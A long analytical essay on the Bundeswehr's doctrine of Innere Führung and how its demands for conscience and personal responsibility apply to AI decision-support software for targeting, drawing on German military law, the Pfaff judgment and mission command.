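# Human judgement and basic values in military AI and decision support

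## The citizen in uniform and military decision software

Innere Führung, literally "inner leadership", is the leadership doctrine of the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. It binds military service to the values of the German constitution, the Basic Law. Its model is the "citizen in uniform", a soldier who keeps a citizen's rights, conscience and responsibility while serving. West Germany developed the doctrine in the 1950s for an army in which people gave orders to other people. The Bundeswehr now wants software that sorts battlefield data, proposes targets and suggests courses of action. The Federal Ministry of Defence (BMVg) requires its use of artificial intelligence to be consistent with Innere Führung.

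### Why West Germany wanted a new kind of soldier

The Federal Republic was founded in 1949 without armed forces. The Allies had disbanded the Wehrmacht, the army of Nazi Germany, whose soldiers had sworn obedience to Hitler in person. The Cold War soon revived the question of rearmament. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer called together a committee of military experts to plan a German contingent for a supranational force that would defend Western Europe. The committee met in strict secrecy from 6 to 9 October 1950 at Himmerod, a monastery in the Eifel hills, and its paper later became known as the Himmerod memorandum.

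Most of that was ordinary military planning, but the fifth section dealt with the "inner structure" of the future forces. *Innere Führung und Transformation der Bundeswehr*, a 2005 article by Elßner, a lecturer at the Bundeswehr's own school for Innere Führung, identifies the section's author as Wolf Graf von Baudissin, a former Wehrmacht officer and the founder of the doctrine. "Inner structure" was itself a Wehrmacht term, so the break with the past was less clean than the founders may have wanted. The section opens by demanding that the spirit and principles of the new force be fixed from the start and for the long term, and that they stay valid through any later changes of organisation. This demand is relevant to the adoption of new technology.

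The doctrine guards against two failures of earlier German armies. The Wehrmacht served a criminal government. The Reichswehr, the army of the Weimar Republic, kept its distance from the democracy that funded it, and critics called it a state within the state. The memorandum addressed the first failure with a right and duty to disobey plainly criminal orders and an oath of loyalty to Europe and the German democratic state. Baudissin's followers addressed the second with the principle of integration, which holds that soldiers should remain part of civil society.

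The Bundeswehr dates its founding to 12 November 1955. The defence magazine Hardthöhenkurier (2025) reports that its guard battalion marked the seventieth anniversary with a solemn pledge in front of the Reichstag building. In 1957 the ministry printed the first *Handbuch Innere Führung*, a handbook mainly for officers. It began with the oath and placed conscience above it. It also presented the officers who had tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944 as models. Elßner points out that neither West German society nor the young Bundeswehr took that view for granted at the time. He has reservations about the religious footing that Baudissin gave the oath, because he argues that a plural society has no single understanding of conscience that an army could presuppose.

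### What "citizen in uniform" means

Legally, a "citizen in uniform" keeps his constitutional rights, although service can restrict them as deeply as any law can, up to the risk of death. Grübel and Müller, in *Verantwortungsvoller Umgang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, base the principle on the Basic Law, above all on its protection of human dignity. The term also carries a moral assumption about people. Another essay, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, describes the soldier of Innere Führung as *mündig*, an adult who can judge for himself and is therefore responsible for what he does.

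In daily service, this shapes expectations about obedience and initiative. The current edition of the Bundeswehr's *Handbuch Innere Führung*, with forewords from 2023, asks soldiers to follow orders out of insight and not merely under compulsion. The handbook, edited at the Zentrum Innere Führung, the school where Elßner taught, insists that soldiers serve in freedom and are in no way small cogs in a large machine. It holds that a free person becomes a full soldier by taking on political responsibility as a good citizen, so on this account civic judgement is part of military competence.

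Here the doctrine is also connected to mission command (in German *Auftragstaktik*, or *Führen mit Auftrag*), in which the superior sets the aim and leaves the means to the subordinate. Mission command depends on subordinates who understand the aim well enough to depart from an order when it no longer fits the situation.

Not everyone in the Bundeswehr has accepted the model. In 2003 the ministry removed the commander of the Kommando Spezialkräfte, the army's special forces, and he later attacked the citizen in uniform in print. He called it an idyllic picture from the Biedermeier era, the quiet decades before 1848, and thought the army should have abandoned it with the first deployment abroad, because German soldiers now had to be able to fight again. Elßner read the episode as a warning that closed units under extreme strain can drift towards the separate military mentality that Innere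 Führung was meant to prevent, and he did not think the problem was limited to one general.

The 2023 handbook's editors argue that an army copes better with the confusion of war, and with late or contradictory information, if its members act on their own responsibility than if they wait for instructions. This reverses the general's argument, which returns with every change in warfare, that the new kind of fighting makes the old model of the soldier a luxury. General Carsten Breuer, the Bundeswehr's highest-ranking soldier, writes in his foreword that responsibility belongs at the lowest possible level. The editors support their claim about military effectiveness mainly by pointing to the troubles of Russian forces in Ukraine. That evidence is thin, and it comes from the institution whose task is to promote the doctrine. Still, the handbook shows that the Bundeswehr believes it would fight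 less effectively if its soldiers stopped judging for themselves.

### What decision-support software takes in and gives out

A decision-support system is software that sorts data, proposes targets or suggests courses of action while a person formally decides. The ministry treats the definition of an AI system in the European Union's AI Act as binding. Under that definition, an AI system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions". A system that only supports decisions may produce the first three, but an officer makes the decisions.

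The software's inputs come from sensors and staff, and include drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals, reports from troops, maps, and the positions and ammunition of friendly units. Much of this data travels over networks that depend on satellites. *Neue Dimensionen* (Y – Das Magazin der Bundeswehr, 2026) names the Bundeswehr's reconnaissance system SAR-Lupe and civilian services such as GPS as the backbone of a modern force's ability to command.

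The computation usually runs in stages. A recognition model trained on labelled pictures marks an object in an image and attaches a label and a score, for instance "rocket launcher, 0.87". A second stage compares that detection with others to work out whether, for example, a drone sighting at noon and a radio signal ten minutes later belong to the same vehicle. A third may look for patterns over time, such as where launchers of this type tend to move after firing. The last stage compares the result with the available units and equipment and ranks the options, such as using a battery that is in range, keeping watch with a drone or moving a unit. The officer sees a map with symbols, a list in order of priority and perhaps a suggested action with a reason.

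The officer does not see how many candidates the software discarded, or what minimum score somebody chose for an object to get a symbol on the map. To see why this matters, suppose sensors capture 10,000 vehicles in a day and 100 of them are launchers. The software finds 90 of the 100. It also flags 1 percent of the other 9,900 vehicles, which makes 99 false alarms. The map now shows 189 launcher symbols, and more than half of them are wrong, even though the software has classified 9,891 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of 98.9 percent.

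Accuracy is one of two example measures of model quality that the BMVg gives in its rules on testing. The other, the F1 score, is harder on rare targets:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of correct hits, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed targets. The example gives 180/289, or about 0.62. Both figures describe the same software on the same day, and an officer who knows only the first figure would probably trust the map too much.

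Everyday language adds to the confusion when people say that software "understands" a scene or "thinks" a column will turn north. In its 2026 concept on artificial intelligence, the ministry calls such words convenient but states that the underlying process consists of algorithms and statistical models working on data, without awareness or intention. This matters for a doctrine about responsibility because a system that cannot intend anything cannot be responsible in the sense used in Innere Führung.

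A weapon system with autonomous functions differs from decision-support software, though both may contain the same recognition model. Targeting is the process of finding, identifying, selecting, approaching and attacking a target, then assessing the result. Decision-support software works on the early steps and gives its output to a person. A weapon with autonomous functions can carry out some steps, such as finding or selecting a target, without further human action. One example is a loitering munition, an unmanned aircraft that can wait over an area, find a target and destroy itself in striking it.

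The German defence ministry (BMVg) writes in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) that people often wrongly equate AI in the Bundeswehr with lethal autonomous weapons. Its definition of those weapons, agreed with the Foreign Office, is narrow. The weapon must be intended primarily for lethal force against persons alone, and it must perceive, assess, decide, act, evaluate and learn from the result without any human influence or control. Since all these conditions must hold, a loitering munition built to hunt tanks would fall outside the definition, and software that only proposes targets is even further from meeting it.

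The complaint is fair, but software can shape much of a decision without being close to a killer robot. Buschhaus and Stenglin, in *Bundeswehr erkennt KI-Risiko*, a report for the broadcaster ZDF, write that a system from the American company Palantir can register several hundred targets at once and decide within seconds which of them to attack. Christoph Markson, Palantir's head of defence business in Europe, makes a more modest claim in the same report, that with AI people can often quickly reach a kind of targeting judgement that would take a human analyst a long time. Whether the software decides or helps to decide depends on what the officer does between the proposal and the attack, which cannot be determined from a description of the software alone.

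### Why armies want it

Thomas Daum, a vice admiral in the Bundeswehr's cyber and information forces, told Buschhaus and Stenglin that for centuries commanders had too little information on the battlefield. He said they now face a flood of it and need artificial intelligence to master it.

In *German army eyes AI tools to expedite wartime decision-making*, Siebold (2026) reports for Reuters on what Lieutenant General Christian Freuding learned on visits to Ukrainian command posts. Freuding took over the German army in October 2025 after years of overseeing arms supplies to Ukraine. Drones and modern sensors had greatly increased the amount of data at the command posts, and the Ukrainians could draw on four years of it. Freuding said AI can deduce from these records how the enemy acted in similar situations and recommend countermeasures, which could greatly speed up work that now takes hundreds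 of people several days. In his view, conventional methods alone would never be enough to "break the adversary's decision-making cycle", meaning to act before the other side has finished reacting to the last move.

These are the expectations of a commander who has seen the tools used in another country's war. He gave no measurement of how much they improved decisions, and speed is easier to demonstrate than quality. Records of past fighting also become less useful when an enemy changes his habits, and a countermeasure based on them may reflect earlier commanders' judgement about which risks were worth taking. Freuding seems aware of at least the second problem, since he suggested training the tools on data from German exercises as well as from Ukraine so that they would fit Germany's operational principles. Some of the doctrine would then reach the software as data, and it is unclear how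 anyone would check that none of it had been lost or distorted.

He stated unequivocally that AI would only advise the soldier and that a human being would always take the "analytical and balanced decisions".

The pressure for speed is partly self-reinforcing, because each side buys faster software in response to the other's. According to theses presented to the Bundeswehr's leadership in July 2022 and reprinted by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, digitalisation and AI demand faster decisions and also accelerate the fighting. The BMVg reasons similarly when it instructs its staff to weigh the risks of not using AI alongside the risks of using it. The risks it lists for not using AI are inferiority to enemy forces, a shrinking pool of personnel, and manual processes in which people are sometimes slower and more prone to error than machines. It also expects to face opponents that give autonomous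 systems authority over attacks.

The handbook edited at the Bundeswehr's Zentrum Innere Führung, however, expects that new means of reconnaissance will not make the battlefield transparent, and that confusion will grow because opponents deceive and manipulate. Daum and the handbook can both be right, since a staff can have more reports than it can process and still not know what the enemy intends. Better sorting would help with the volume of reports, but deception calls for people who doubt what the sorted picture shows them. The handbook therefore wants soldiers with practice in critical thinking.

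### The ministry's concept K-9000/102

The ministry's concept on artificial intelligence (K-9000/102) sets out how the ministry intends to combine these aims. It came into force on 9 April 2026, and a public version appeared in August 2026. The ministry issued it as an internal instrument, and the head of its Innovation and Cyber department approved it. As a "conceptual document", it sets a framework and identifies the remaining work, while more detailed regulations, such as one on managing AI risks, are to follow. The public text is based "largely" on a classified version, so outsiders cannot tell what the ministry removed.

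The concept covers the ministry's whole area of business, both the armed forces and the civilian administration, and applies to trials as well as regular use. A language model that drafts office memos and a recognition model in a weapon system fall under the same framework and, in principle, the same risk management. The BMVg says that human control over critical decisions is especially important for personnel management software.

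It matters more for combat, though, because the main civilian law largely does not apply there. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to a legal opinion of January 2025, which the BMVg attaches to the concept, the exemption depends on a system's purpose, so use by the Bundeswehr does not by itself make a system exempt. Soldiers who help after a flood, for example, may be pursuing a civilian purpose. Merely asserting a military use is not enough either. Software that proposes targets in war is almost certainly exempt, but it remains subject to the constitution, international humanitarian law (the law that governs armed conflict) and the ministry's own rules.

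One of those rules requires that the use of AI agree with the "values, norms and principles" of Innere Führung, the doctrine of 1950. Such use also presupposes a careful weighing of technical possibility against military responsibility. The ministry wants AI to be a supporting tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. People keep control over critical decisions, although in the ministry's view control does not always require a human act at the moment of attack. Staff must be able to check whether an output is plausible and to act when it is wrong. In critical areas they must keep practising without AI, because skills fade with disuse and an enemy may jam the system when it is needed.

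All of this fits the citizen in uniform well enough, but the concept's section on ethics does not name any property of a targeting system that an engineer or buyer could check to establish that the system agrees with Innere Führung. The section refers instead to NATO's principles for responsible AI, which are easier to check because the alliance is developing an assessment toolkit for them.

One passage is also in tension with the Himmerod memorandum. Baudissin wanted principles that would outlast changes in the organisation, whereas the BMVg calls for ethical principles to be continuously evaluated and, where necessary, adjusted, to keep pace with technology and to face opponents who do not share German values. It adds that its staff should take account of "normative changes of preference" in times of crisis and conflict. This can be read mildly, since Innere Führung has always been described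 as dynamic and the ministry wants any adjustment to happen in step with international law. Lieutenant General Michael Vetter, the department head responsible, also names the free democratic order as the supreme premise of the ministry's risk management. But a constitution matters most in a crisis, and telling staff to expect norms to shift then gives a hurried commander or buyer a justification for relaxing them.

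There is pressure to move quickly. Freuding told Siebold that he wanted to "get something up and running quickly", and said American products might have practical advantages because armies already use them. Daum, by contrast, rejects Palantir's software to preserve national control. Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*, see considerable gaps in what the Bundeswehr can do on a digital battlefield and want the ministry to adapt its planning and procurement. The ministry tells its staff that the rules should enable responsible use and not substantially restrict or delay it. It plans for engineers to retrain models on new data and, after fresh validation, update them during a mission.

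Baudissin could assume that soldiers would fight with roughly the same tools they had trained on, and that the facts behind an order had been weighed by a person who could be questioned afterwards. Neither assumption is safe now. Does a doctrine built on personal responsibility still bind when software prepares the decision and the armed forces buy that software quickly and keep changing it?

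## Conscience and the limits of obedience

A citizen in uniform owes obedience only within the limits of the law and his own conscience. Eva Högl, then the German parliament's commissioner for the armed forces, and Jüngst wrote in *Innere Führung und Künstliche Intelligenz zusammen denken und gestalten* that a soldier obeys because he sees that the order agrees with the values of the Basic Law. The Bundeswehr handbook goes further in its chapter on duty, which says the compulsion to obey should come from within the soldier. A picture caption there claims that anyone who carries out a fire command is convinced of its necessity. That is hard to believe of every gunner, but it shows how much the doctrine expects, since a soldier has to get reasons from somewhere before he can be convinced.

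The same chapter argues that this inner obedience should become second nature. It quotes the philosopher Schelling, who held that a person who must remind himself of his duty before doing right is not conscientious. Soldiers under fire need quick habits, but people also follow habits without weighing anything. When an officer approves a proposed target, the approval itself doesn't show whether it came from conviction or routine.

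### Orders a soldier may or must refuse

Under Section 11 of the Soldiers Act, soldiers must obey their superiors and carry out orders to the best of their ability, completely, conscientiously and without delay. The German for "conscientiously", *gewissenhaft*, contains the word for conscience, although in everyday use it mostly means "carefully". Under the same section, it is not disobedience to ignore an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. Training slides from a Bundeswehr air force school for non-commissioned officers illustrate the first exception with humiliation and the second with cleaning the boss's private car. They add a third exception for orders that a soldier cannot reasonably be expected to follow. According to the slides, soldiers of every rank should ask themselves whether an order is binding.

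The superior also has a duty to give orders only for official purposes and within international law, statute and service regulations, and he is responsible for the orders he gives. The government's 1955 bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Rechtsstellung der Soldaten*, already contained these rules.

The law is stricter about orders to commit crimes, which a soldier has a duty to refuse. Under Section 5 of the Military Penal Code, a subordinate who commits a crime on orders is guilty only if he recognises that the act is unlawful or if this is obvious from the circumstances he knows. According to a summary in HRRS, an online journal of German criminal case law, a court read this provision to mean that a subordinate normally has no duty to check the facts behind an order and must obey promptly. He must still object or refuse if what he knows convinces him that the order is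 criminal, or if only blindness to the law could keep him from that conviction.

Suppose a battery commander is ordered to fire on a rocket launcher at certain coordinates, and the vehicle turns out to be a milk lorry. If he did not know this and nothing made it obvious, he is not guilty, and the responsibility lies with whoever gave the order. The rule is humane, since a gunner cannot investigate every target, but it also discourages soldiers from acting on their doubts. A soldier who has doubts but obeys is usually safe from punishment. If he refuses and the order was lawful, he may have committed an offence, and the Soldiers Act excuses such a mistake only under narrow conditions.

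### The Pfaff judgment

The leading German case on conscience and military orders concerns software. American and British forces attacked Iraq on 20 March 2003. *Von der Pflicht zum Frieden* (Narr, 2006) recounts that the next month Major Florian Pfaff, who worked in a Bundeswehr IT post, twice refused orders on grounds of conscience. The software, SASPF, served to streamline the Bundeswehr's administration. *軍人の良心と言論の自由に関する覚書* (松浦), a Japanese law journal article on soldiers' conscience and free speech, reports that Pfaff had orders to work on the project and to supervise subordinates.

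Germany had declined to join the Iraq war but helped its allies by letting American military aircraft cross its airspace, guarding American bases in Germany and taking part in NATO reconnaissance flights over Turkey. Pfaff believed that the war broke international law and the German constitution. DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* reports that he had no guarantee that the software would not support the war, and that he argued he would be aiding Germany's contribution by working on the software.

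A military court demoted a German major to captain in February 2004. On 21 June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him of breaching his duties of obedience and loyal service (Baudisch, 2017, *Germany v. N*). The judges relied on freedom of conscience, which Article 4 of the Basic Law guarantees to soldiers as well as other citizens.

Under a definition the Federal Constitutional Court gave in 1960, a decision of conscience is a serious moral decision, made in terms of good and evil, which a person in a particular situation experiences as so binding that he could not act against it without serious distress. A court has to ask how serious and binding the decision was for him, and he does not have to prove that his view of the world was right. Pfaff therefore did not need to show that administrative software had helped anyone bomb Iraq. A political dislike of an order does not meet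 this test, nor does a professional opinion that the order is a bad idea.

The defence ministry disliked the ruling and objected to the court's serious doubts about the legality of the Iraq war. *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007), from the German civil liberties association Humanistische Union, describes guidance that the ministry wrote for its legal advisers and law teachers, at first for internal use only. The guidance aimed to minimise the effect of such decisions on operational readiness while still respecting freedom of conscience as the constitution requires.

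The worry behind the guidance is reasonable. If a soldier's conviction can release him from an order, his commander cannot be sure in advance who will obey. The causal chain from office software to a foreign war is also so long that a similar one could link almost any military job to almost any war. The ruling's admirers, who are campaigners, see a large gain in rights. Humanistische Union's *Meinungsfreiheit für Soldaten* (2017) calls its importance almost epochal, and Narr's pamphlet contrasts it with *Kadavergehorsam*, the obedience of a corpse. Their praise does not resolve the problem of predictability.

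A soldier who refuses an order still takes a serious risk. In March 2025 the same court upheld the dismissal of a soldier who had repeatedly refused orders to be vaccinated against COVID-19 (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Entfernung aus dem Dienstverhältnis; wiederholte Verweigerung von Befehlen zu COVID-19-Impfung*, 2025). The provisions listed at the head of the judgment include bodily integrity and free expression but not freedom of conscience. The case is therefore probably little guide to the reach of the Pfaff ruling, but it shows what can happen to a soldier who refuses on other grounds.

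### Can a soldier answer for a machine's advice?

Pfaff refused to help make software, whereas the officer at a modern command post has to decide what to do with its output. Bodemann and Popp, a major general and a lieutenant colonel, apply the principle of conscience to this officer's situation in *Innere Führung im Zeitalter der Künstlichen Intelligenz*. They argue that the individual conscience is the last authority and that AI cannot and must not replace it. They quote Baudissin, who wrote in 1954 that the deadlier and more far-reaching weapons become, the more an army needs people behind them who know what they are doing. In their view, a person must make the decision to act and bear final responsibility for it, and anything else would mean the end of Innere Führung.

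They would call it grossly negligent for a superior to ignore AI, because he owes care to his troops. They also want soldiers to check the machine's results in the spirit of *Hinterbandkontrolle*, a term from the days of tape recording, when a sound engineer listened to what had actually reached the tape while the recording was still running.

An army could satisfy the demand for final responsibility on paper, though, by having an officer sign whatever the system proposes. A stricter argument is needed to say what is wrong with that:

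1. A soldier may act only on what he can answer for.
2. He can answer only for what he can understand and refuse.
3. So advice that he can neither understand nor refuse is incompatible with Innere Führung.

The premises support this conclusion and a stronger one. If being accountable for advice requires both understanding and the power to refuse, lacking either is enough to rule the advice out.

The premise that one should act only on what one can answer for is stricter than German law if it applies to each soldier separately. The battery commander in the example may fire on coordinates he has not checked, and the law can excuse him because the superior who gave the order answers for it. The premise is more plausible if it applies to the chain of command as a whole, so that someone in the chain must be able to answer for the choice of target. An officer who approves a target because the software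 ranked it first is that person, because no superior answers for the software's ranking. He is relying on advice rather than an order, so his understanding of the advice matters more than the battery commander's understanding of the order.

**Understanding.** An obvious reply is that soldiers have always acted on things they could not check. Few officers could explain how a radar set filters out ground echoes, and a scout's radio report may be wrong in ways nobody at headquarters can detect. Intelligence services pass on assessments without naming the source. If understanding meant following every step, the doctrine would have ruled out most of the equipment the Bundeswehr has ever owned.

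Högl and Jüngst ask for less than that. Their example is Prometheus KI, a crisis-warning system that a Bundeswehr command has been trying out since 2021. It reduces more than 10,000 news reports a day to about 50 relevant ones. They want its users to know which sources it uses and the basic criteria by which it selects reports. They argue that soldiers who cannot follow, even in outline, how the software produces its picture of the situation cannot base decisions on that picture in good conscience or from conviction.

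It is sensible to expect operators to know roughly what their equipment measures and when it tends to fail. A radar operator meets this standard, but it is harder to meet with software that recommends targets, for two reasons. First, unlike a range finder's reading, a ranked list of targets mixes a factual claim (this is a launcher) with a judgement about what matters (strike it before the bridge), and the officer may not notice which is which. Second, software may offer an explanation, but it has no duty to be honest. A commander can ask a human scout how close he was and whether he saw the launch tubes, and the scout has a conscience and duties of his own.

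The strongest argument for allowing opaque advice is that armies already accept unsourced intelligence reports. These reports also mix fact with judgement, and the officer cannot question whoever wrote them. Armies accept them because a service with a known record vouches for them. So opacity alone does not make advice incompatible with the doctrine. An officer may rely on a system he cannot see into if someone accountable vouches for it and he knows how well it has done in conditions like his own. Otherwise his trust has no basis, and he could not explain afterwards why he acted on its advice.

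Almost any decision-support system formally allows its user to refuse a recommendation, since it will have a "reject" button. In practice, refusing takes time, another source of information and some courage. Grübel and Müller note that a soldier must trust his own judgement enough to act against the machine, yet he knows that he also makes mistakes. They want the Bundeswehr to train soldiers for this dilemma in *Lebenskundlicher Unterricht*, its classes in moral judgement, which military chaplains mostly teach.

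A hypothetical case shows why the dilemma is uncomfortable. Software labels pictures "launcher" or "no launcher" and is right 90 percent of the time. An officer judging the same pictures is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On average, they disagree on 26 of every 100 pictures, with the software right on 18 of those and the officer on 8. If the officer only wants to be right as often as possible, he should always defer to the software, but then he contributes nothing to the decision.

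Refusal can still make sense. An officer often knows something the pictures do not show, for instance that a neighbouring unit parked its recovery vehicle there an hour ago, and then the 80 percent figure no longer applies to him. The calculation also covers only whether the object is a launcher. Whether to fire at a real launcher beside a full hospital is a question about values, and the software's 90 percent figure is irrelevant to it.

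The one thing an officer cannot refuse at all is an omission. Prometheus KI passes on about one report in 200, so a user sees about 50 of every 10,000. He can dismiss any of those, but he can do nothing about the other 9,950 unless he has a way to look at some of them.

The argument therefore holds in a narrower form than its wording suggests. It rules out advice whose reliability the user cannot judge and advice that he could reject only in theory, but it does not rule out every system whose workings are hidden from him.

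### The argument from dignity

Grübel, a member of the Bundestag, and Müller make a similar demand on the basis of human dignity. They also base on it the idea of the soldier as a "citizen in uniform" and rules for how soldiers treat civilians and enemy combatants. They conclude that a weapon that uses AI is compatible with these values if people retain responsibility and control.

This argument lacks a reason why dignity should require a human decision rather than simply the fewest wrongful deaths. Grübel and Müller themselves use the second standard when they argue that AI can help to protect civilians. They suggest that with better technology, the German order to attack a tanker lorry at Kunduz in Afghanistan might never have been given. If machines made fewer mistakes, dignity by this standard would count in favour of letting them decide more.

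Defenders of the human decision can reply that killing a person without anyone having weighed his life treats him as a thing, even if the target was correct. I don't expect this to persuade everyone, and a civilian under fire might well prefer the more accurate system. Bodemann and Popp focus on the soldier's dignity, and would ask of any AI system whether it tends to turn soldiers from responsible subjects into mere objects with no chance of ethical reflection. This version suits decision support better, because it follows directly from the doctrine's picture of the soldier and needs no theory of what the dead are owed. However, it protects the soldier's conscience, and the people he might kill benefit only if he uses that conscience well. Bodemann and Popp also think AI might make the use of force more humane, but they want the Bundeswehr to keep checking whether the improvement is real.

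Dignity puts pressure on governments to buy military AI as well as to hold back. Grübel and Müller hold politicians responsible for what they fail to do, and consider them morally obliged to use AI to protect soldiers. In their view, waiting too long can be negligent. They approve of the public debate about arming Germany's Heron TP drone but think the decision should have come much sooner.

### Rejecting a recommendation

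The Military Penal Code, the *Wehrstrafgesetz (WStG)*, defines an order as an instruction to behave in a particular way that a military superior gives to a subordinate with a claim to obedience. Software is not a military superior, so its recommendations are not legally orders. An officer who rejects them has not disobeyed anyone and does not need the protection that Pfaff needed.

That changes as soon as a superior adopts the advice. By the same definition, an order can be general or for a single case, and can be written, spoken or given "in another way". A brigade commander who tells his batteries to engage the highest-ranked targets as they appear has given an order, which may reach the batteries through the same screen as the advice. The officer at the battery needs to be able to tell the order from the advice. If it is an order and the drone video plainly shows a school bus, he must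 refuse. If firing would violate his conscience under the 1960 definition, he can rely on the Pfaff ruling.

But a soldier who hesitates will usually do so because he thinks the label on the screen is wrong. This is a doubt about a fact, so the test for a decision of conscience does not fit it. He can object, and a good superior will listen. If the superior insists and no crime is obvious, the law gives the soldier every reason to fire. Under the doctrine, soldiers should question what the screen shows them, yet the law protects them least when they have this kind of doubt.

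Even where no superior has given an order, the officer risks more blame by rejecting the software's advice than by following it. If he approves a wrong target, he can point to the system's score, but if he rejects a real launcher and it fires an hour later, the log will show that he overruled a correct recommendation. His next appraisal may suffer, and the rules on disobedience do not help him because nobody has accused him of disobedience. The ministry could remove much of this risk with a service regulation stating that an officer who rejects a recommendation and records a sensible reason has done his duty, even if the software later proves right.

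## Mission command when software gives advice

An officer who wants to reject a recommendation needs a standard to judge it by. In mission command, that standard is the superior's intent: the desired result and the purpose it serves. Software can identify every vehicle correctly and still recommend a lawful action that defeats this intent.

### How a mission order works

Suppose a battalion is defending a river. The battalion commander tells a company commander the intent, which is that the brigade will counterattack across the river at 06:00 the next morning. The company's task is to stop the enemy from crossing at the road bridge until then. It gets three platoons, a section of engineers with mines, and first call on the artillery.

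According to *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on the American version, a superior in the German tradition gives a subordinate a clearly defined goal, the resources and a time frame. The subordinate then makes his own plan within the superior's intent. A company commander, for example, decides whether to dig in on the near bank or mine the bridge, even if his superior would have chosen differently.

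Mission command adds to ordinary delegation a duty to depart from the task when the situation changes. Subordinates must act on what they see, even if this breaks earlier instructions. If the enemy turns towards a ford eight kilometres to the north, a company that stays at its assigned bridge carries out its task but does not do what its commander needs. The company commander should move and report as soon as he can, without waiting for permission if the delay would make him too late.

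Mission command grew out of the Prussian reforms that followed Napoleon's victory at Jena. The reformers realised that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond better if they could act on what they knew. The German drill regulations of 1888 made the method official after decades of argument. In *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, Hofstetter, Geller and Gerster stress a technical cause, which is that nineteenth-century armies moved so fast, over such distances, that nobody could direct a battle from the centre. If technology created the need for mission command in this way, newer technology might make it unnecessary.

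### American, British and German versions

American field regulations of 1905 said that an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate". The U.S. Army's 2012 doctrine used "mission command" for a philosophy, a staff function and a system, and leaders drew different conclusions about what it required of them. The 2019 edition returned to "command and control" for the exercise of authority and kept "mission command" for an approach that lets subordinates decide as "appropriate to the situation".

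Practice has been harder to fix. An analysis in War Room, a journal of the U.S. Army War College, covered 52 student research projects on mission command, and the students named bureaucracy in garrison as one obstacle to it. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence* (2026) reports that on 30 June 2026 the Army closed the centre that had shaped the doctrine for 16 years.

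The British Army's 2021 leadership doctrine is based on a framework that separates command, leadership and management. Hofstetter and colleagues define command as concerning the mission, leadership the people, and management the organisation. On this view, mission command needs all three. An army can adopt the right doctrine and still have staff procedures that punish initiative.

NATO, to which all three countries belong, uses a definition of mission command in which the centre sets a clear intent and leaves its execution to lower levels. The superior says what he wants done but need not say how. Hofstetter and colleagues argue that delegating only execution makes the idea empty, because the Russian army decentralises execution too. They want only the intent to come from the centre. Their objection also applies to the American wording, because someone has to judge how much freedom is appropriate,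 usually the superior.

In Germany the freedom also has a moral basis, because Innere Führung expects soldiers to obey from insight, but this basis was added only after the Second World War. Hofstetter and colleagues, citing the historian Martin van Creveld, credit Auftragstaktik with much of the tactical advantage that the Wehrmacht kept at lower levels until almost the end of the war. Mission command makes an army better at pursuing an aim but places no limit on what that aim may be. The Bundeswehr relies on the constitution and on the soldier's right to refuse on grounds of conscience to provide that limit.

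### Does shared data free junior leaders?

Company commanders used to depend on headquarters for almost everything they couldn't see themselves. With a shared digital map, they can see neighbouring units, reported enemy positions and the state of their own supplies, and can coordinate with their neighbours without asking. A paper summarised in Air University's *Mission Command* argues on these grounds that AI decision support can strengthen decentralised decisions, provided that it does not weaken the commander's intent or disciplined initiative. Hofstetter and colleagues add that software running on frontline equipment could help small units decide faster than the enemy without waiting for headquarters. Jamming and cyberattacks strengthen the case for local software, since a unit that needs a distant server for every decision cannot make decisions when the link fails.

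Soldiers at the lowest levels of command also have more to decide than they used to. Kott, a defence scientist, told Breaking Defense (2024) that two soldiers with a drone can now do a lot of damage.

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want software to condense reports on their way up and distil guidance on its way down. They treat unequal information as a pillar of mission command. A general who receives only a summary cannot easily interfere in the details, which is an advantage that advocates of the shared map tend to miss, but somebody has to decide what the summary leaves out.

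This hopeful view still rests mostly on promises. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) announced that the service's Next Generation Command and Control system was ready to spread across the force and would let every level from soldier to corps use AI. In February, forward observers in Hawaii had used a prototype to send a digital request for fire from an observation post, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge* (2026). This shows that data can leave the front quickly, but it doesn't show who makes the decisions once the data arrives. DefenseScoop's *Next Generation Command and Control* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has warned that gaps in information could hinder the Army's network plans. Observers have credited mission command for Ukraine's tactical superiority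 early in the Russian invasion, which supports the doctrine but provides little evidence about AI.

### Or does it let headquarters direct every move?

In 1996 Robert Bateman predicted the opposite, writing in a US Army magazine that mission command would die with the last company command that lacked digital equipment. Presumably he reasoned that the Prussians trusted the man on the spot because he knew more than the staff did. That reason weakens once headquarters can watch the same drone video as the company, and a general who can see a mistake coming will find it hard not to intervene.

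The usual argument against central control is that a senior commander cannot pay attention to everything. Suppose a brigade has 27 platoons, each needs a decision every ten minutes, and each decision takes the brigade commander two minutes. Even with perfect data, he would need 54 minutes to make the decisions required for every ten minutes of battle. Software might help by drafting all 27 instructions at once for him to approve. Commanders' limited attention used to protect junior leaders from interference, and automation removes some of that protection.

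Hofstetter and colleagues quote the French Army's observation that centralising digital tools and bureaucratic complexity can "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative". This is the best evidence on either side because it comes from an army's own experience of digital tools, but it does not separate the effect of the tools from that of the bureaucracy.

Armies also centralise for reasons other than technology. Research reviewed by the Australian Army Research Centre suggests that they do so when their governments fear coups or repress ethnic groups, or when their societies are strongly hierarchical, even if they fight less well as a result. Hofstetter and colleagues similarly expect command culture to determine whether AI centralises command, and think Western armies are well placed to use it to empower subordinates. That is plausible, but the troubles of the American and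 French armies suggest that armies can delegate less in daily practice than their doctrine prescribes.

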